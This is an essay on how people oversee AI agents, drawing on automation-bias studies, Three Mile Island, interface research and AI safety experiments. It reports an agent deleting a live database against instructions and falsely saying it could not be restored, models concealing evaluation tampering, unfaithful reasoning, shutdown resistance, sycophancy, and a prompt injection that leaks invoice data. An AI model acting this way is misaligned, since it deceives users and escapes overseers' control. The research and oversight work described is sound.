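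In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with two colleagues in 1999. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters explained that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

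The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed those six 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The events were therefore easy to see, and having the aid led people to overlook them. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65 percent of the time even though the instruments contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the six.

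Overestimating the aid does not explain this, since the students guessed that it was about 82 percent reliable and the true figure was 94 percent. The aid also helped on balance. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

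A silent error in an agent's code can lead the programmer into either kind of error. It is an omission if she doesn't look for a problem because no check has failed, and a commission if she hands in the work because the agent said it was finished and correct. The two may need different remedies. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that explaining both kinds of error to people reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. Adding a second crew member, ordering people to verify every instruction, and putting the word "Verify" next to each one had no detectable effect on either kind of error. These were students using a simple aid, and nobody has repeated the experiment with AI agents, but a reminder to "verify the output" under an agent's answer is much like the "Verify" label that had no detectable effect.

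Skitka also asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to check the other evidence, or check it and dismiss it. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer indicated a problem with one engine while the gauges indicated a problem with the other, and learned how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people weigh the evidence sensibly once they have it, so they follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't check.

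Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people can check an automated aid's diagnosis and still follow it when it is wrong. The participants were engineering students who looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. They had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each person had opened. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 people followed it, and 11 of them had opened all the readings needed to refute it, while the other seven had not.

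People who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply at the readings that contradicted it. Those who looked at these readings but still missed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace, as if completing the procedure without taking in the numbers. Skitka's students could not fail in this way, because the story stated outright that the gauges and the computer disagreed. The five programmers whose checks exposed a silent error to no effect may have failed in a similar way, although some of them may not have known what the right output was.

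### Shortcuts of professional developers

Professionals also choose checks that are quicker than reading the code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts to review finished work, each of which can detect only some kinds of error.

Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan. One looked at the plan, raised any objections and did not care what the agent did between planning and finishing. Checking the plan would catch an agent that had misunderstood the task from the start, but not one that planned to subtract refunds and then failed to do it.

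Besides relying on passing tests, developers glanced at the function names, the list of changed files and the agent's summary. A quick look can reveal a missing file or an unneeded function, but it is unlikely to reveal that the code ignores refunds, because a faulty billing function has the same name as a working one.

The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent with work the developer didn't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Reading every line is normally a thorough check, but it reveals little if the reader can't tell good Go from bad. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but both may leave out refunds if the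 request never mentions them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can inspect everything an agent produces. Reviewers also have to start again after each correction, since the agent may have changed other parts of the code. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line of serious software, but others accepted much less scrutiny for a prototype, where an error does little harm. Quick checks become dangerous when reviewers rely on them to catch errors they can't detect.

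### Judging tests that an AI wrote

One of the developers suggested that people could treat the code as a black box and let the AI rewrite it at will, if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. Tests are shorter than the code they check, so this would save a lot of reading. It would work only if people can tell a good test from a bad one.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, could judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, for example that a list is in order, and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They recognized 74 percent of the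 correct assertions as correct and 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

A programmer's approval is a weak check on whether an assertion is correct. Programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if half of a set of assertions are wrong, approval raises the chance that one is right from 50 to 59 percent.

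In the hardest example, a function returns the elements that two lists share, listing each once. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The two versions behave the same on lists without repeats, so anyone who tried only ordinary examples like these would not have noticed the error.

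Adding an explanation in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and they made people more confident than no explanation did. Experience did not predict accuracy either, although skill had seemed to help in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The two results may not conflict, because finding the refund error meant working on code and devising a test, while here people only had to judge a line already in front of them. Both studies also relied on programmers' own ratings of their ability.

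The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models probably write fewer wrong assertions, but Kaufman and Murali expect people to have the same trouble judging the ones that remain. The functions were short and self-contained, which should have made judging the assertions easier than it is in a large program.

Ten more developers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They decided that an assertion was wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of those they had worked through an example that made it fail. In 14 of the 18, they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. People therefore tended to look for a revealing example only after something had struck them as odd. In the main experiment, programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they rejected and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

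## Misreading the agent's explanations and intentions

An overseer who notices something odd may find an innocent explanation for it. The night crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania explained away one warning after another for more than two hours, starting with a lamp they had misread.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to one of the two reactor units at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. It should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. As the President's Commission that investigated the accident explained, the lamp showed only that the control system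 had sent the signal to close the valve. Over the next 100 minutes, the reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water.

The operators had confused a command with its outcome. Someone who relies on an agent's report can make the same mistake, because what she told the agent to do, what it says it did and what actually happened can all differ.

| | Command | Report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
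| Relief valve | Close | The lamp indicates "closed" | The valve stays open |
| The shop's discount test | Fix the failing test | "All tests pass" | Customers can still use a code twice |
| Replit's agent, 2025 | Change nothing without permission | The deleted data can't be restored | The user restores the data |

An agent's report can be wrong even if the agent faithfully passes on what it has received. Suppose the shop's agent asks a payment service to refund a customer. The service answers "request accepted", the agent reports that it has refunded the customer, and the bank rejects the payment an hour later. Like the lamp, the report reflected the command rather than its result. In other cases, the agent itself misreports what happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents misrepresented what their tools had returned or wrote reports that concealed failures.

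### Replit's deleted database

The third row of the table comes from a case in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

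When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that rolling back to an earlier version could not restore the data, but he tried it and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

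The agent made the true admission and the false statement about the rollback in the same confident tone. A user who took the admission as a sign of honesty might have believed the false statement too and given up on the data. The word "panicked" also explains little. A language model that has to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context, and people who delete things by mistake often say they panicked. The word doesn't identify what in the model, its instructions or the software led to the command.

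### How a first explanation survives

Psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experts make decisions, published an account of sensemaking with several colleagues in 2007. Like Landman's model of surprised pilots, it is about frames, the explanations people use to interpret what they see. When a sign doesn't fit, people can question the frame, compare it with another or replace it. They can also keep the frame and explain the sign away, which is often sensible because gauges fail and most oddities are trivial.

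The operators at Three Mile Island had a reasonable explanation for most of what they saw. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, with recorded temperatures reaching 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept the pipe at nearly 200°F for some time, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. Meanwhile, steam was pushing water into one tank while the reactor was running dry. The operators saw the tank's water level rising and concluded that the system had too much water, which they had been trained to fear, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. They did not change their minds even when an alarm signaled water in the basement of the reactor building and the main coolant pumps shook violently.

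Explaining signs away one at a time discards the evidence they provide together. Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the valve is open, and then sees five independent signs, each twice as likely if the valve is open as if it is shut. No single sign is strong evidence, but together they multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 24 percent. That would be ample reason to close the backup valve. If the operator dismisses each sign because it has an innocent explanation, the operator's estimate stays at 1 percent.

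More signs may therefore not be enough to make people abandon a frame, and a newcomer can help. The crew closed the backup valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. The manufacturer's representative had asked about that valve in a conference call shortly after six. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The Commission could not determine who was responsible for closing it. But in research on simulated nuclear emergencies, David Woods found in 1984 that crews often caught their own errors in carrying out a plan but generally needed someone from outside to correct a wrong diagnosis.

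These findings come from control rooms, and applying them to agents is an inference. The problem is probably worse for an agent's overseer, because the operators had to come up with the leftover-heat explanation themselves, whereas an agent can supply an innocent explanation for every odd sign as soon as she asks. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation without identifying what it was based on.

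### Reasoning text that leaves out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an overseer can often read this text in the trace. The text can mislead her by omitting or misstating what drove the action, in which case researchers call it unfaithful. Even when the text contains the real reason, she may still misunderstand why the model acted.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that might influence the model, seeing whether its behavior changes, and checking whether what the model writes mentions that influence. In 2025 a team at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

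Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used a similar method to study why models take surprising actions. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning for the investors. They then removed possible reasons for the warning one at a time. Removing the human rights content lowered the rate to 35 percent, while removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about ten percentage points.

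The model's own justifications gave a different impression. When it had to explain its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time, legal compliance in 97 percent of cases and ethical concerns in 84 percent. A reader who counted mentions would have underrated human rights, the strongest cause in the experiments. When the researchers asked the model to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agreed with the experiments. But the ranking didn't show how heavily the model's concern depended on who would read the email. With the same files, it disclosed the problem in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 29 percent of those to a reporter and 11 percent of those to landlords.

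Reasoning text can still point to the right explanation. In another of their tests, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making an evaluation too easy, so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 47 percent of runs. In its reasoning, it often wrote that it should be consistent with the earlier copy. To test this explanation, the researchers attributed the tampering to an employee instead, and concealment fell to 7 percent. When they kept R1 from writing sentences about its earlier copy, concealment fell from 47 to 33 percent, so those sentences seem to have affected its behavior somewhat.

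An overseer can learn more from what an agent's reasoning includes than from what it omits. If the agent writes that it will delete a discount test because it can't get the test to pass, she has good reason to stop it. If the reasoning never mentions the test, she can infer little about whether the failing test caused the agent's actions.

### Readers who infer the wrong story

The second failure occurs when people misread a model's reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They took reasoning that the models R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they concluded that the removed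 sentence had influenced the original later sentence.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. People who took longer over a question or knew more about AI did no better. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time.

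The text can defy a reader's expectations. In one example, the model has to work out how far James runs each week if he runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. It restates the problem, remarks that it should break this down step by step, and later writes that each sprint is 60 meters. A reader might reasonably pick the sentence that gives the distance, but the correct choice was the remark about breaking the problem down.

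But the example also shows a weakness of the test. After the experimenters removed the sentence with the distance, the model could still read "60 m" in the original problem. A participant who picked that sentence may therefore have been right about what information the model used and wrong only about which deletion would change the text. The experiment shows that people can't predict the effect of removing a sentence. It is weaker evidence that they would misunderstand why an agent deleted a file, since the texts were short mathematical solutions with no tools or actions. Scores also depended heavily on the model. Participants scored 38 percent on R1's reasoning and 21 percent, below chance, on Qwen-3's.

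Unfaithful explanations and misread explanations need different remedies. Teaching overseers to read more carefully can't recover a reason the agent left out, and a complete explanation won't help an overseer who can't tell which part of it mattered. In either case, the overseer learns more by changing one condition and rerunning the agent than by rereading its explanation.

### A glitch or a motive

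Overseers also have to judge whether an unexpected action will happen again. Suppose the shop's developer finds one deleted test in March, another in April and a third in May, and assumes each time that the agent was tidying up. If the agent had tried and failed to repair each test before deleting it, and had left alone obsolete tests that still passed, tidying is a poor explanation, and she has mistaken a pattern for unrelated incidents. She can recognize the pattern without believing that the agent means to deceive her, because training that rewarded passing tests could also produce it.

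The opposite error is to mistake an accident for a plan. Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the software that monitors it. That looks like sabotage, but the agent might have made a mistake, in which case retraining it to be loyal would not fix its coding. Mirsky and colleagues likewise distinguish failures of reliability from strategic deception. They also point out that selective disclosure can mislead someone even if every statement is true, as "all tests pass" did, so checking each sentence of a report for falsehoods isn't enough to show whether the report is misleading.

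*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns against reading too much into AI behavior. It examines research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took such anecdotes as evidence of real language. Herbert Terrace later analyzed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim's signs. He asked whether apes simply kept signing until they got what they wanted.

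Summerfield and colleagues' strongest argument is that an alarming action is evidence of a hidden goal only if the model would be less likely to take it without one. In one well-known experiment, models answered questions wrongly after researchers had instructed them to, which an obedient model would also do. In another, a model blackmailed an employee in a fictional story that closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving models the same kind of conflict with harmless content, such as a choice between two desserts. If the models waver just as much, the menacing story adds no evidence of a motive. They also argue that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything that acts a little like a person, and that researchers who worry about AI may be especially inclined to find what they fear. They accept that scheming is possible, and they want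 better experiments because the risk could be serious.

Researchers involved in some of the criticized work accept much of this, but they reply that the need for controls depends on the purpose of a test. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but a single counterexample, however contrived, is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. They also defend words such as "wants" and "pretends". They argue that if a model plays a character that consistently acts on certain goals, describing those goals is the clearest way to describe its behavior. Any definition of deception also has to refer to what the deceiver believes.

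One could also reply that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. Both points can be right, because the formula for an overseer's threshold has separate terms for the probability of a wrong action and the harm from missing one. A developer can stop an agent over a 5 percent chance of sabotage without persuading herself that sabotage is likely.

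### A survival motive or an unfinished task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some models disabled a script meant to shut them down. The models were working through a series of math problems when a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. Their motive is disputed. They might have been trying to survive, or they might have been trying to finish the problems because nobody had made clear which instruction took priority.

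Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes experiments with a similar setup. The researchers counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. It did so in 7 percent of runs at first, and in 84 percent when they had told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. They then tested conditions where the two readings predict different results.

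| Change | If the model wants to survive | If it wants to finish the task | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown takes priority over the task | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops | 100% |
| Also say that the model will be wiped and replaced | Resistance increases | No change | 100% |
| Request shutdown only after the task is finished | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops | 100% |

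OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each condition. These results favor the unfinished task as the explanation, though the models may have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. The models may also have realized that nothing was at stake. In 89 percent of the runs where Gemini received the advance instruction but still didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* describes conflicting directives like these as a common way for a test to produce behavior that looks interesting but is an artifact.

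Clearer wording does not always remove the problem. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind had tried Palisade's earlier clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own. Small differences in wording therefore seem to matter a great deal, and a user can't be expected to find the one wording that works.

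A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" misses the worrying part, which is that the model had worked out that shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. One of the researchers replied that the model was only pursuing the task it had been given, which is no evidence of a general urge to preserve itself. They disagree mainly about how far the behavior will spread as models improve, which this experiment can't show.

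The agent's motive also matters more for preventing a repeat than for the first response. The researcher whose agent was deleting her inbox had to stop it whatever the cause, but giving her instruction again more clearly would prevent further deletions only if the agent had lost the original instruction.

### The warning about GPT-4o

Organizations can explain warnings away too, even when several people sense that something is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them even when their ideas were bad or their anger was misplaced. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

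OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, describes what the company knew before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. ISPR's *Perils of presence* highlights OpenAI's decision to release the update after considering whether to hold it back because of the testers' impressions alone.

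The favorable user test had the same weakness as the supplied checks in the refund task. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic update would probably have done at least as well as a sound one. OpenAI read the users' approval as a sign of quality. Its release checks did not test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The testers had noticed something, but it seemed to be a matter of style and too minor to outweigh the numbers.

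This is OpenAI's own account of a chatbot, and the right warning is easier to recognize once the outcome is known. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens before most releases, stopping every time would delay many good updates. But an easier option than stopping or going ahead would have been to ask the testers for the replies that felt wrong and compare how often the old and new models agreed with users who were mistaken.

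## Interfaces that show what the agent did and what it is about to do

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's explanation has to look at what the agent did. The trace records this, along with much that she doesn't need. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined agents' traces from 96 web tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Of the 1,177 steps, 297, about a quarter, helped to verify the answer. The rest were steps such as page loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches. An interface therefore has to select and arrange the steps it shows, and researchers have begun to measure which arrangements help people catch errors.

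### The current mode and what it permits

Cars, robots and aircraft usually display their mode as a word or an abbreviation. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers on such displays and found no common vocabulary for the modes and many complaints that the labels are too simple. Aircraft have gained more modes while the displays have hardly changed, and pilots have to remember what a code of three or four letters means for the flight. A developer who sees "auto" on her screen likewise has to remember which of her rules that mode suspends and what will end it.

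In a cockpit full of screens, adding another indicator can confuse or overload the crew. Pilots tend to reject sound as the main channel for these cues, and in one study drivers responded worse when the steering wheel vibrated. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues see more promise in software that predicts conflicts between user and system, which would leave fewer for the display to prevent. They doubt that prediction can replace the display.

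An interface can also describe what the system does in each mode, as well as naming the mode. One cockpit design in the review kept the mode label and added a separate display of the autopilot's behavior. A coding agent's interface could do this in one line. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents have modes called assist, approve and autopilot. In approve mode, the default, the agent may change the user's project files without asking, but it needs confirmation before it writes elsewhere or submits a job. This limit exists partly because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. A user can't tell any of this from the word "approve", which could just as easily mean that the agent asks about everything. "Edits project files without asking, asks before other changes" would probably be clearer.

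Who changes the mode also seems to matter. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer that could take over some of the work. In half of the sessions, the software switched the automation on and off, and in the other half it only suggested a switch and the aviator decided. The experimenters paused the simulation at intervals to ask questions, such as which tasks the software had taken over during the last round. On questions of this kind, the aviators averaged 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 when they made the switches themselves and 0.57 to 0.70 when the software did. Part of the difference may be that people remember their own actions. For a coding agent, asking first would be most useful when a change loosens the limits, for instance by restoring the developer's old rule that lets every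 Python command run.

Most studies of mode displays took place in simulators or laboratories. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

### The next action

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent may run commands, open files or install software without affecting the code it produces. A developer who reviews only the diff can't tell that the agent read customer records. Unless she also searches the trace, the permission prompt is her only chance to notice.

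An approval prompt is useful only if it describes the action that will run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that software can execute a different action from the one the user approved. It recommends that the prompt show the tool, file and recipient from the software's own record, not from the agent's description, and checking again if any of them change after approval.

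*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* distinguishes approval prompts that offer only yes or no from those that let the user edit the action first. If the agent is about to email a report to the whole company, an editable prompt lets the user correct the recipient instead of refusing and explaining why.

Many actions never produce a prompt because an earlier rule already allows them. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents and found, according to Yan's summary, that users often have to choose between approving the same things repeatedly and leaving the decision to an automated reviewer whose reasons they can't see. A permission they gave in advance may also not suit the situation in which the agent later uses it.

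### The combined effect of several steps

An approval prompt can describe the next action accurately without showing what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and then report to an outside auditor, with the restriction "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

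The researchers tested four approval screens for such cases with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person answered 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. In the invoice case, the simplest screen would show only a short description of sending a file. The next would add the exact file and recipient. The full log would also show the words "summary totals only" and list every earlier step in order, including the agent's selection of the raw rows. The last screen would contain the same facts as the full log, but with a statement directly above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the restriction.

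| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Exact action, restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

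Most of the improvement came from adding information. The full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description, and stating the combined effect cut them by another 8.3. The experiment can't show which part of the third screen helped, because that screen added both the user's restriction and the history of steps. Perhaps a reminder of the restriction alone would have produced much of the improvement, with far less to read.

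The benefit of the last step, stating the combined effect, is uncertain because so few people used each screen. Each volunteer saw six unsafe requests, so two people who approved everything would contribute 12 unsafe approvals, more than the difference of ten between the last two screens. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers gave seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two screens, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

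Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly with each screen, from 110 to 103 of 120, so some of the extra refusals reflect greater suspicion. But signal-detection sensitivity (d′), calculated from the pooled counts, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the last screen, so people also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

How much those refusals matter depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the last screen would stop about 31 more unsafe actions and block about 580 more legitimate ones. At the median response times, people would also spend about 47 more hours on the requests. That may be worthwhile for payments and customer data but hardly for temporary files. People would probably also stop reading the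 longer screen after many harmless requests, as they do with other prompts.

Software has to produce the statement of the combined effect, and it can get it wrong. The researchers built a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually do and keeps a family tree of files. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor gives it all the ancestors of the files that went into it:

ancestors of the new file = its inputs + all ancestors of those inputs

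The tree links report.csv to the raw invoices even if the agent renames or copies it. But a harmless file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor has to examine how the agent derived report.csv and compare that with the user's restriction.

In a separate test, the monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless cases. Without the links between files, it recognised 48 of the 80 violations that depended on several steps, down from 69. In the experiment with volunteers, every statement was correct, and nobody knows yet whether people would notice a wrong one. A confident but mistaken statement could lead them to approve an action they would have questioned if they had seen only the log.

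*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's actions by goal instead of by time. The deletion of the discount test would then appear under "fix the failing test", where it would look much stranger than between two routine commands. The effect of this grouping on how often overseers catch unexpected behavior has not yet been measured.

### The agent's assumptions

Users rarely specify a task completely, so an agent has to choose how to fill the gaps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people notice these choices in Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for agents that browse the web and run code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

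In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the full trace, which included text, screenshots and a final summary. One task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Over four visits, an estimate $5 too low makes the calculated saving $20 too low. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the correct answer.

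The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three people who realized this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The answer therefore depended on choices that were the user's to make, and the agent had made them without drawing attention to them.

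Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many focused on the final result. Reading the trace could also mislead them. In another task, one participant believed the trace when it listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether an agent's finished answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick next to each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the price of a museum membership, for example, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

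| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so the specification beat the flowchart by only six judgments. Each summary also came with its own tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier to check. Still, the flowchart may have done badly because it presents mainly the agent's approach, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the approach seemed reasonable. For example, "look up ticket prices, look up pass prices, compare" is a good plan even if the agent guessed the youth price.

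The third study tested a working screen that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

Participants who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary trace, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, or two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came from accepting two more right answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen.

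With the new screen, participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They were less confident (4.2) when they rejected one. The ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the trace, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a green tick. Many participants also repeated the task in their own browser, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two screens.

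It may be better to show the agent's assumptions while it is still working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues for this because many later formulas can depend on one assumption, which is hard to trace by the end. But asking the user about every choice would bring back the problem of too many prompts. Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to ask more questions, preferably several per interruption.

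### What the agent did not find

A trace records what an agent did, and an overseer can easily overlook what is missing from it. In the aquarium task, the most important fact was that the agent had not found the youth price. A summary that gives a total without mentioning this makes the estimate look like a price from the website.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed their final screen to mark a requirement with a red cross if the evidence contradicted it and a yellow question mark if the agent had found too little evidence. The overseer can then see whether the answer is wrong or somebody still has to look something up, such as a missing price. In the design study, one participant put the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed more confidence than the evidence justified.

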